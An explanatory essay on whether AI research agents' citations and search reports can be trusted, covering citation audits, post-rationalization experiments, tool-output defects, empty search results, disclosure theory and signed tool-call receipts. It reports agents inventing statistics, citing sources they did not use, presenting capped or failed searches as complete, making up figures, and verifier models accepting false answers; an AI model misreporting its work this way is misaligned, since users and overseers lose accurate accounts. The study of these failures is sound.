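On 20 research tasks, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. Low recall did not always mean that a system had made things up, since only about 11% of the errors in MS-Agent's final reports were hallucinations. Some reports cited the system's internal notes instead of the web pages behind them, so the reader had nothing to check. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often an exact statistic attributed to a source that did not contain it.

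In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, although the researchers made mistakes more often. The researchers made mistakes in 70.8% of their sampled sentences, compared with 30.9% for the orchestrator. The orchestrator's share of the final errors was higher because it left out some of what the researchers wrote, and because the method traces each error backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invented a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

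AI-Q's searchers made errors in 3.8% of the excerpts they took from single pages, but in 62.0% of the sentences they wrote to summarise several pages. Hirsch and colleagues therefore gave the orchestrator the excerpts instead of the searchers' notes. On 50 tasks, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall by about the same amount. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so the recall gains of about five points are promising but uncertain.

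### Why the rates differ between studies

Some of the differences between these results come from the systems, but many come from how researchers count. Suppose an answer has four sentences and a single link at the end, and the linked page supports all four. Onweller and colleagues' method assigns the link to every sentence and gives a score of 100%. ALCE requires each sentence to have its own citation, so the answer's recall is 25%.

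A system that rarely cites sources can get a very low citation score even if it invents nothing. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored 4.78 and 1.03 out of 100 for citations, mainly because they seldom attached sources. One of them still ranked second of the three systems tested for factual accuracy.

How partial support is counted can matter even more. In Jeong's audit, 37.4% of the citations pass if only full support counts, and 84.1% pass if partial support counts too. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers at 39.5% precision with ALCE's formula and 72.3% with a revised one.

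Researchers also have to decide how to count claims whose cited pages they cannot open. Haque and colleagues put these in a separate category, together with claims whose links were too general to check. They found that 69.6% of the claims in Gemini's reports were supported, 17.3% were not, and 13.1% were impossible to verify. Leaving out the last group would raise the supported share to about 80%.

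How often references are missing or made up also depends on the subject and the available tools. Jeong contrasts the biomedical audit, in which 0.7% of the cited papers were missing, with a study of mathematical writing in which almost 54% of the references were made up. Jeong's models could search databases that return real paper numbers, which probably explains some of the gap.

An average error rate can differ greatly from the rate for the system a particular user has. DeepSeek-V4 produced 72% of the citations in Jeong's audit, so the overall wrong-paper rate of 15.9% mostly reflects that model. If each of the three models counted equally, the rate would be about 30%.

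## Whether the model used the source it cites

A page can support a statement that the model would have written without it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation *faithful* only if the document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Citation audits do not test for this effect.

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system retrieves one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But a model that learned the answer in training might write "Berlin", then search for a document that agrees and cite the same one, which is called post-rationalization. If it searches only for the word "Berlin", it may cite the nightlife document instead, an error that a reader could at least notice.

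Some systems post-rationalize by design. They write the whole answer and then run a separate search for documents to cite, so those documents cannot have influenced the answer. The experiments below mostly concern models that write citations along with the answer and may or may not have used the sources they cite.

### The planting test

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the context should not move it while the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues built a test on this idea. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of their cases went as follows:

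1. *Answer.* The model received five passages and a question about who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that supports the answer.
2. *Plant.* The researchers copied four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage was a plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Passage 1 stayed in place.
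3. *Check.* The model answered the question again. It still named Ledger, but it now cited passage 4.

In the original test in 2024, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer, Cohere, had trained to answer from retrieved documents. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked that document at random, 57% when it was relevant but uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. The researchers calculated the 12% from only the 936 of 1,344 answers in which the original statement reappeared. As a share of all 1,344, the rate would be about 9%.

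### Subtracting what happens without the planted words

A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control and subtracted its rate:

Attributable rate = P(model cites the passage, with planted words) − P(model cites the passage, without them)

When the model had not cited the passage before the words were planted, the control rate is zero by design, because removing those words restores the original prompt and the researchers had set the model to always give the same answer to the same prompt.

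On Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%). The rate was 14.8% on HAGRID and 9.1% on QAMPARI, which also use Wikipedia. It was 2.9% on RAGTruth, which has web passages and longer answers, but the study could not determine which of these differences mattered.

The control makes a large difference when the researchers plant the words in a passage that the model has already cited for another sentence. The control rate for citing that passage anywhere in the answer is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the model had cited. Planting the words lowers the rate to 79–90%, which would suggest that post-rationalization is rampant if there were no control to compare it with. The last two columns below count only citations for the claim whose words the researchers planted.

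| Question set | Any citation, words planted | Any citation, control | Citation for that claim, words planted | Citation for that claim, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 84.1% | 100% | 13.0% | 0% |
| QAMPARI | 78.9% | 100% | 13.0% | 0% |
| HAGRID | 82.0% | 100% | 19.7% | 0% |
| RAGTruth | 89.6% | 100% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

The planted words therefore moved the citation for about 11–20% of these claims, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. This artefact does not necessarily explain the 55% in the original study, because Wallat and colleagues looked for citations attached to the planted statement itself.

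Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. None of them post-rationalized measurably less than the original model. R-Search post-rationalized slightly more on all four question sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 percentage points. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches. Still, the result makes sense, because the reward for a correct answer is the same whichever passage the model cites.

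### What a moved citation shows

A moved citation shows that the model's choice of source depends on wording, but not that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in passage 1 both times and then matched its finished sentence to passage 4. A model that answers from memory might also cite passage 1 both times because it fits best. The planting rate can therefore be higher or lower than the share of answers that come from memory.

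The model may also have cited passage 4 simply because the prompt told it to use only the numbered passages and, after the planting, that passage did contain words from the answer. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but have not checked by hand how often it applies. This explanation seems weak in the Ledger case, because the four words do not state whom Ledger plays. The researchers also always put the words at the end of the passage, a position that might attract citations.

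Other studies also find that citations depend on superficial features. *CITECHOICE* (2026) turned the prose in 113 documents into bulleted lists without changing a word, and estimated that this shifted a search agent's citations by 6.7 percentage points. *OmniTrace* (2026) asked models to cite parts of audio recordings. Of 120 responses that gave a time span, 32 repeated the example span from the instructions.

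### Changing the fact in the source

Researchers can find out where an answer came from by changing a fact in the retrieved passages. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the false number, and had relied on memory if it repeated the original.

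For example, when the passages were altered to give 1866 as the start of the Seljuk Empire, a model still wrote the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the passages. On another question, the same model followed the altered passages and gave 1967 as the iPhone's release year, so its citation was faithful even though the answer was false.

Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the answers that researchers could classify came from memory. The four largest models cited sources in 89–100% of these answers, about the same share as in answers that came from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used the source.

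These rates depend on how far the new number is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers changed the years by two to five years and 16.3% when they changed them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date may be good judgment, so the smaller change is the better test. The largest model's answers sometimes included the altered date with a warning that it looked wrong, which is more useful to a reader than either date without comment.

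Khan and Bhuyan found that citations moved in 14.0% of claims for the same 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions. Abbas and colleagues found a lower rate for answers from memory, 8.2% in their main test. The comparison is rough because the question sets and prompts differ, but it suggests that some citations move even when the answer came from a passage.

Citations can also identify evidence that an answer depends on. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested systems that search a database of linked facts, using 25 questions the model could not answer unaided. Removing the cited items changed 68–80% of the answers, depending on the system, while removing the same number of random uncited items changed 31–53%. In the main system, accuracy fell from 76% to 36% without the cited items. Models may rely on sources much more when they do not already have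 the answer.

When the model already knows the answer, "use" becomes hard to define. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) point out in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that a removal test may then give a supporting passage a score near zero, because the model can answer from memory without it. Changing the fact in the passage shows whether the model follows the passage or its memory when they conflict, but the model may have drawn on both when they agreed.

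A model can also follow a passage even when it can recall the fact without it. In tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 claims, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. This makes unfaithful citations hard to detect without rerunning the question. The best signals they found compared the model's predictions with and without the passages, but these mostly measured whether the model could recall the fact. They used one such signal to flag suspicious claims, and for every model, fewer than half of the flags were right.

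### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that control citing. They asked, for example, for the capital of Uganda, and gave the model either a document with the answer or an unrelated fact of the same form. They then copied internal activity from one run into the other and measured how much this changed the model's tendency to cite:

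Score = (L after copying − L with irrelevant document) / (L with relevant document − L with irrelevant document)

L measures how strongly the model prefers the opening bracket of a citation to a full stop. A score of 0 means copying the activity had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the tendency to cite.

Whether the model cited the document depended heavily on matching names. An early layer of the model marked "Uganda" in the document, and the mark carried over to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text was identical in both runs, but copying the activity at that one word from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Many later components also contributed. Disrupting a single one could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring a single one typically recovered only 10–30%, so several conditions apparently have to hold before the model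 cites.

Van Dort and Heuss suggest that a process running alongside answering may determine whether the model cites a source, because activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on citing. They also found that amplifying the components that promote citing restored more than 90% of missing citations with little effect on whether answers were correct. This fits their suggestion, but they did not map how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may overlap.

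The study covers one 8-billion-parameter model and mainly traces its behaviour with a single short document. In that setting, the name was also an easy way to tell a relevant document from an irrelevant one. A model that matches names there might use a more careful method with long documents that all mention Uganda.

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that models keep track of where an answer came from. The researchers asked four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters whether an answer they had just given came from a document or from their own knowledge. Removing or replacing the document after the answer never changed the models' replies about the source. The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored internal state for the question and answer from one run to the other.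 The reply always switched to match the run that the state came from.

The models were therefore not just searching the document again for a match. But the stored state might record only that a relevant document was available, not that the model used it. Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which is true. If the state records only availability, their result would fit well with the mark that van Dort and Heuss found on the name in the question.

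### Whether use matters if the source supports the claim

Someone could object that none of this matters to a reader as long as the source supports the claim. A historian, too, may remember a date and then find a book to cite for it, and the book is no worse as evidence.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes sources that support an output from sources that influenced it, and argues that different purposes need different kinds of attribution. If a reader wants to settle one claim, opens the source, and has good reason to trust it, the source is the evidence, and how the model reached its answer adds little.

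Whether the model used the source matters to a reader who does not open it. If the citation is faithful, the answer probably shares the document's strengths and errors. If the model answered from memory, citing a respected journal makes the answer look reliable when it may not be.

A reader who opens the source and finds that it agrees with the answer may still have only weak evidence, because the model may have written the answer first and then searched for a page to support it. If a model does this and finds an agreeing page for 90% of its true answers and 60% of its false ones, finding one multiplies the odds that the answer is true by only 1.5.

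Whether the model used a source also matters when the source turns out to be wrong. Suppose a journal retracts a paper, and a hospital removes it from the collection its AI model searches. If the model relied on the paper, its answer should change. If it learned the claim in training, it may keep repeating the claim and cite another paper that seems to fit. The model is unlikely to recognize the retraction on its own. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted in 82–88% of cases.

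Updating a source causes a similar problem. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. Before the change, an assistant that reads the policy and one that remembers it give the same correct answer with the same citation. After the change, the one that relies on memory may still answer "30 days" and cite the new policy. Checking the citation could catch that error, but checking it before the change could not have shown which assistant would fail. Abbas and colleagues imitated this kind of change in an experiment. Even when they changed the dates only slightly, the two models they tested kept the old date in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases.

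Knowing that a cited source supports a decision is least informative when someone needs to know why the system made it. Suppose a bank's assistant recommends rejecting a loan and cites a rule on minimum income, and the applicant's income is below the minimum. The rule supports the recommendation, but the assistant might have recommended rejecting anyone from the applicant's neighbourhood, whatever their income. To find out, an auditor would have to rerun the case with only the income changed, and again with only the address changed.

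## What a supported report can leave out

A report can match the source it came from and still be incomplete. An agent reported 20 documents from 1920 in Jeffries's archive, where 4,772 matched. It was accurately repeating the tool's output, "Found 20 document(s)". The year was not unusual, since 90 different years had more matches than the tool could return in one search.

### How a tool's wording changes what agents claim

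Jeffries traced such errors to the formatters that put tool results into words, and sorted them into four kinds: scope, completeness, uncertainty and provenance. The capped search for 1920 is a completeness defect. The worst scope defect was in a tool that looked for a word inside a document but read only the first million characters of each field. Its output mentioned this limit if it found the word in a longer document, but if it found nothing, the output left out the limit and included the words "Searched the FULL text". Fourteen documents had transcripts longer than the limit, and in seven of them at least one word first appeared beyond it, in one case starting 72 characters too late to be found.

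To measure the effect on agents, Jeffries took 40 real tool results, ten for each family, and described each one twice, once with the defect and once with the missing information supplied. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same question five times from each description, giving 1,200 answers. The table shows the share of answers that contained an unsupported claim in the 32 cases that Jeffries had not used to adjust the grading.

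| Defect family | What the output left out | Incomplete wording | Full wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The search stopped after a million characters | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | More documents matched than the tool returned | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | A number identified a document, not a scan | 100% | 94% |

Unsupported claims fell by 62 to 92 percentage points in three families and by only 6 in the fourth. The 62% for completeness would be higher under stricter grading. Jeffries let agents write that the search had found 20 documents and counted an error only if they gave 20 as the archive's total, but many users would take the first statement to mean that the archive held only 20.

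The missing facts may not explain all of the improvement, because the wordings also gave different instructions. In the scope example that Jeffries prints, the incomplete wording allowed the agent to tell the user that the word was not in the transcript, and the full wording forbade it. Jeffries also chose cases with known defects and did not let the agents search again, so the percentages do not show how often such errors happen in normal use.

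In the provenance cases, the user asked for a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, the agents usually offered it as the scan number, and only 7 of 120 answers said the output contained no scan number. Jeffries concludes that software should check an identifier's type instead of relying on the agent to read a label.

Agents also sometimes overlook a stated limit on results. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) tested agents on office tasks with search tools that return at most five results, a limit stated in the tools' documentation. The best model completed 98% of the tasks, but leading models still occasionally treated five returned calendar events as the complete list. None of the agents made that mistake with Jeffries's full wording, possibly because the notice appeared in the result itself and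 gave the number of missing documents.

Such errors can grow when an agent interprets and reports a tool's output. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools in an environment called ToolUniverse, uses the term "silent amplification" for cases where an agent treats a valid but restricted response as sufficient evidence, and so presents a limit of the tool as a scientific claim.

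### Checkers with the same gaps

Developers often have a second model check an agent's answer against the tool output. To test this, Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case, such as a claim that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and showed it to three verifier models with either the incomplete or the full description. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete description and rejected it all 90 times with the full one. Only the description had changed, so it must have caused the reversal. For provenance, the full description reduced acceptances only from 18 to 14 out of 30.

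A verifier that accepts every false answer gives the user no reason to believe the answers it accepts, because it is at least as likely to accept a false answer as a true one.

Using a model from another company does not solve this. In the same three families, verifiers accepted 92–95% of the false answers that other companies' models had written from the incomplete wording. Two models may have different weaknesses, but neither can find a limit that is missing from the text they are given.

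Jeffries then tested whether giving verifiers the missing facts helped them catch these errors. Two verifiers judged each of 46 false answers about scope and completeness, with and without those facts. The table shows how often they accepted the answers.

| Question to the verifier | Tool output only | Tool output and missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

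The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they had the missing facts and had to judge whether the answer was correct. In a grounding check, a verifier judges whether the tool output supports the answer, so it can ignore facts outside that output. The 0% rate of accepting false answers is also optimistic, because Jeffries had already worked out which facts were missing and supplied them, whereas in ordinary use nobody may know that any are missing.

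A checker therefore needs evidence that the agent did not have, such as the tool's code or a separate count from the database. Jeffries gave coding agents the source code of the archive system and asked them to check whether the output each tool gave the model matched what the tool did. The agents found both of the defects that were still live and twelve more that Jeffries had not listed. Jeffries knew the original defects when writing the instructions, so finding those two again is weak evidence that the method works elsewhere. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent system, was a better test. The same instructions uncovered an OpenClaw tool that reported messages as not found when they were older than the history it had searched, and one of OpenClaw's maintainers accepted a fix.

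### Why "nothing was found" is harder to verify

A checker can confirm that Alice sent an email by seeing one message from her, whatever else the search missed. To confirm that there are no emails from Alice, the checker has to go through the whole mailbox or have good reason to think that the search did, because any message the search missed could be from her.

The strength of an empty result depends on how likely the search was to find the item if it existed. Call this probability s. If the search never reports an item that does not exist, an empty result multiplies the odds that the item is absent by:

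P(nothing found given absent) / P(nothing found given present) = 1 / (1 − s)

The report "I found no penalty clause" can leave out how likely the agent was to find such a clause if the contract had one. Suppose a user initially thinks the contract is equally likely to contain a penalty clause or not. If the agent would find an existing clause 80% of the time, an empty result multiplies the odds of absence by 5, leaving a 17% chance that the clause exists. If the agent would find it 99% of the time, that chance falls to about 1%.

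*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) states when missing evidence justifies a flat "no". The evidence must be complete for the area it covers, and that area must include everything the question asks about. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference, in any track, has "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all the papers, the answer is no. If it is missing from the top 20 search results, or from a complete index of the main track only, the answer is unknown.

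Min and colleagues tested three smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on pairs of questions that differed only in what the evidence covered. Without special instructions, the models wrongly answered "no" in 37–76% of the cases where the answer was unknown. They did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that the evidence was partial, and under the main prompts they recognised this in at most 28% of cases. When the text stated its coverage and the models were given the rule and told to reason step by step, they got both questions in a pair right 95–100% of the time. Larger models may be better at inferring coverage, but stating it is easy and helped these models.

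Checking models can also treat evidence that doesn't mention a claim as contradicting it. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, gave its fact-checking model a rule that such evidence never refutes a claim. It reports that without this rule, a naive judge counts too many claims as false.

### Empty results with other causes

A search can also come back empty because the tool could not interpret the request. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, although both responses indicated success. The same service could also ignore a filter. When the company size was written in the wrong format, the search returned 160,884 people, the same number as a search with no size limit. That error is harder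 to notice than an empty result because the user gets a long and plausible list.

Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary requests that required filtering by department. The service accepted 18 terms, but its instructions named only one, and all 88 scored attempts used a term it did not accept. The models tried "information security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", for example, when the accepted term was "it". The researchers also let the agents continue to a final answer, and 94 of these runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of the 94, the agent told the user there were no matches, and in 12% it made up a figure. Agents tried a different term in 11 runs, but none of them recovered the missing results.

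Most of the answers expressed some doubt, but the user still couldn't tell from them whether the people don't exist or the search failed. Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description reduced the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. The failure depends heavily on the service. Two other services the researchers tested produced no false empty results, partly because models could guess the accepted terms. The researchers are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach these services, but they have released a record of every call.

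Many search tools have the opposite problem and always return the closest passages they have, even if none contains the answer. For *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index and asked agents 557 questions whose answers it no longer contained. With the ordinary tool, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on average declined to answer in 24.4% of cases and gave wrong answers in 64.5%. When the tool returned a message that it had found nothing reliable and the index might not contain the answer, they declined in 83.7% of cases and were wrong in 10.5%. Placing a warning above the irrelevant passages raised the rate of declining by at most 5.4 percentage points.

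Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly ignored the message. They declined in only 3.2% of cases, and in 39% they gave a correct answer from memory. A correct answer is useful, but a user who saw the assistant run a search may think the answer came from that search.

Deciding when a tool should return such a message is also hard. Chandradevan and colleagues knew which articles they had removed, but a real tool has to judge from the passages it finds. With a strict language model as the judge and Qwen3-8B, the tool refused at least once on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in the two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

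### What a search must disclose

For a user to rely on an empty result, the search has to provide enough information to estimate s. A useful record would include:

- which collection the tool searched, and when someone last updated it;
- the query as the tool interpreted it, including any filters it ignored;
- how much of the collection the tool examined, and any errors or limits that left material unread;
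- the total number of matches, or a notice that the tool cut the list short.

For the assistant searching for Alice's emails, this would mean naming the folders it searched and the address it looked for. "No messages from alice@example.com in the inbox since 1 March" is a weaker claim than "Alice hasn't written to you", but the search can support it. If Alice also writes from a personal address, the user can see that the next step is to search for that one.

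The user can also test the search by asking for something they know is there. If the assistant cannot find an email from Alice that the user remembers reading, its failure to find others is little evidence that they don't exist. If it does find the email, the search works for at least one message, though it may still miss older ones or those in other folders. When a filtered search returns nothing, Li and colleagues recommend repeating it without the filter. If thousands of records then appear, the collection is not empty and the filter needs checking. The agent must not report the unfiltered records as if they met the original condition. One model in their study came close to doing this when it dropped the department filter and received more than 42 million rows.

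### Silence as bad news

Economists have studied a related problem, in which a seller knows more than a buyer and chooses what to disclose. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may say nothing or be vague but may not lie. If the seller says the box holds at least six, the buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and received a higher price. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

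The same reasoning works for any scale of quality. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay 0.5, so sellers with products worth more than 0.5 would gain by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers would then have an average quality of 0.25, so those above 0.25 would disclose too. This continues until only a seller with the worst possible product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

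Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but cannot misreport it. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything relevant. Milgrom points out that this works only if the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the rest is better than the worst one reported. Everything the buyer hears is true, but the buyer can allow for the selection only because he knows how the salesman chose.

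### When the speaker may have no evidence

Company managers often withhold information even when disclosing it would cost the company nothing. One explanation, from Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who knows nothing.

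Suppose a value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the speaker learns it half the time. An informed speaker discloses values above some cutoff t and withholds those below it. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) gives the condition that t must equal the value the audience expects after silence. A speaker who learns that the value is exactly t therefore does equally well by disclosing it or staying silent.

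Silence can arise in two ways. With probability 1/2, the speaker knows nothing, and the expected value is 1/2. With probability t/2, the speaker knows the value and withholds it, and the expected value is t/2. The average over both, weighted by their probabilities, is:

E(value given silence) = [(1/2)(1/2) + (t/2)(t/2)] / (1/2 + t/2) = (1 + t²) / [2(1 + t)]

Setting this equal to t gives:

t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

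An informed speaker therefore withholds every value below about 0.41. If the true value is 0.2, silence leads the audience to expect 0.41, about twice as much. That expectation is reasonable, because 0.41 is the average value across all silent speakers. About 71% of these speakers know nothing, and the audience can't distinguish them from the 29% who are hiding something.

If the speaker were informed 90% of the time, the same calculation would give a cutoff of about 0.24. If the speaker were always informed, the cutoff would be 0, which is Grossman's result. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) makes the general point that, for a fixed cutoff, silence becomes more suspicious as the speaker becomes more likely to have information. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* also shows that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has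 received information.

### How far the theory applies to AI systems

Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel and does not mention noise. It may have found no complaints, found some and left them out, or never looked at the reviews. Like Dye's audience, the user should not treat silence as proof that the hotel is quiet or that it is noisy. A log showing that the assistant opened 200 reviews would rule out that it never looked. Either those reviews contained no complaints or the assistant left them out, and the user could open the reviews to find out which.

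Milgrom's condition also applies here. A complete search log with the total number of matches helps the user in roughly the same way that verifying the claim "I have reported everything I know" helps the buyer. Milgrom's salesman with limited time is like an assistant that has to fit many documents into a short summary, except that the user usually does not know how the assistant chose what to include.

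The theory assumes, however, that a speaker can withhold the truth but cannot lie. AI systems also make false statements, including false claims to have reviewed everything, so an assistant's assurance that it has left nothing out cannot replace a verified one.

The theory also assumes that the speaker wants the audience to believe something in particular, which is why silence counts as bad news. But a cap on search results is not an attempt to persuade. Jeffries's tool listed documents in order of their earliest year, so the 4,752 it left out were not worse or less relevant than the 20 it returned. A user who learned of the gap should have concluded that the list was incomplete, but nothing about what the missing documents contained. Suspicion in Grossman's sense is more reasonable when training has rewarded a system for pleasing its users or appearing successful, because the system may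 then leave out unwelcome findings more often than welcome ones.

Above all, Grossman's seller has counted the apples, whereas the agent in the archive had no information about the other 4,752 documents. It could not have disclosed them, however suspicious the user was. If the user had asked whether 20 was the total, the agent could only have searched again or guessed. Pressure to disclose has to be put on the developer who writes the tool's output, since the developer can make the tool report the total.

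## Proving where the data came from

Even a tool that reports its total number of matches helps the user only if the text in the report came from that tool. The model might have invented the text, or a person or program might have altered it on the way. Cryptography can partly establish where the text came from, but each method proves less than its name suggests.

### Hashes and signatures

A *hash function* turns data of any length into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing "3 emails" to "5 emails" in the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who keeps a file's hash can later check whether a copy is identical. But anyone can compute a hash, so a matching hash is not evidence of who made the file.

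With a *public-key signature*, the signer uses a private key to sign the data, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to make new signatures. HMAC is a simpler method that uses one shared key both to compute a code from the data and to check it. The checker recomputes the code and compares it with the one that came with the data. Anyone who can check an HMAC could also have forged it, so it is good evidence only for people who trust everyone who has the key.

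A valid signature shows that someone who could use the key signed exactly this data. An attacker can obtain a misleading signature without breaking the signature scheme, by stealing the key or getting its holder to sign the wrong data.

### Signed receipts for tool calls

A *receipt* is a signed record of a tool call and its result, made outside the model. Basu built a system called NabaOS that makes one for every call. The key belongs to the runtime, which is the software that runs the agent and carries out its tool calls, and the model never receives it. If a user asks for messages from Alice, the process goes as follows:

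1. The model requests a mail search, and the runtime performs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an identification number, the tool's name, a hash of the query, a hash of the raw output, the number of results, a few extracted facts such as the sender and subject, and the time.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with its secret key.
4. The model receives the raw output and the receipt's number. Its instructions are to answer the user and to label each factual claim with the kind of evidence behind it and the receipt it relies on.
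5. A checker compares each claim with the receipt, and the user sees the answer with a trust level, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

The printed formula for the signature is:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(id | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

The signature formula as printed leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change the number of results from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. An auditor with a copy of the raw output could catch the change, because the signature covers the output's hash. Adding the two fields to the formula would fix the problem.

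The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge.

| Kind of claim | Example | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct observation (*pratyakṣa*) | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | A receipt with the same count and facts |
| Inference (*anumāna*) | "Alice seems worried" | Receipts for the facts behind the inference |
| Comparison (*upamāna*) | "Alice writes more often than Bob" | A valid comparison |
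| Testimony (*śabda*) | "Reuters expects interest rates to rise" | A receipt for fetching the Reuters page |
| Absence (*abhāva*) | "No emails matched" | A receipt with zero results |
| Ungrounded | Any claim with no tool evidence | Nothing, so the checker flags the claim |

Several of these checks are much weaker than the claims they apply to. The inference about Alice passes if the search found emails from her, even if they are cheerful. The claim about interest rates passes if the agent opened a Reuters page, regardless of what was on it. A claim of absence passes if the search returned nothing, even if it covered only a small part of the mailbox.

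The labels also depend on the model applying them correctly. Claude followed the labelling instructions about 92% of the time and open-weight models about 85%. The checker treated an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded. A model that labelled every guess as direct observation would be harder to catch, although the checker could still find invented calls and wrong counts.

### How well receipts catch errors

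Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 agent responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were correct, and each of the rest contained one of six types of planted error, with 200 examples of each type. The table compares the share of errors NabaOS caught with the results for a classifier that uses only features of the response and for a method that runs the model twice and flags differences.

| Planted error | NabaOS | Classifier | Asking twice |
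|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% | 38% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool returned results | 91.3% | 60% | 35% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% | 41% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% | 52% |
| Inference stated as fact | 82.3% | 72% | 55% |
| Citation of a page the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% | 48% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the correct responses. But the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%, which is inconsistent with the overall rate.

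A lookup should always detect that a receipt does not exist, so the misses probably arise when the checker works out what a sentence claims. Chinese responses provide some evidence for this, because the checker sometimes misread large numbers, which Chinese groups in ten-thousands.

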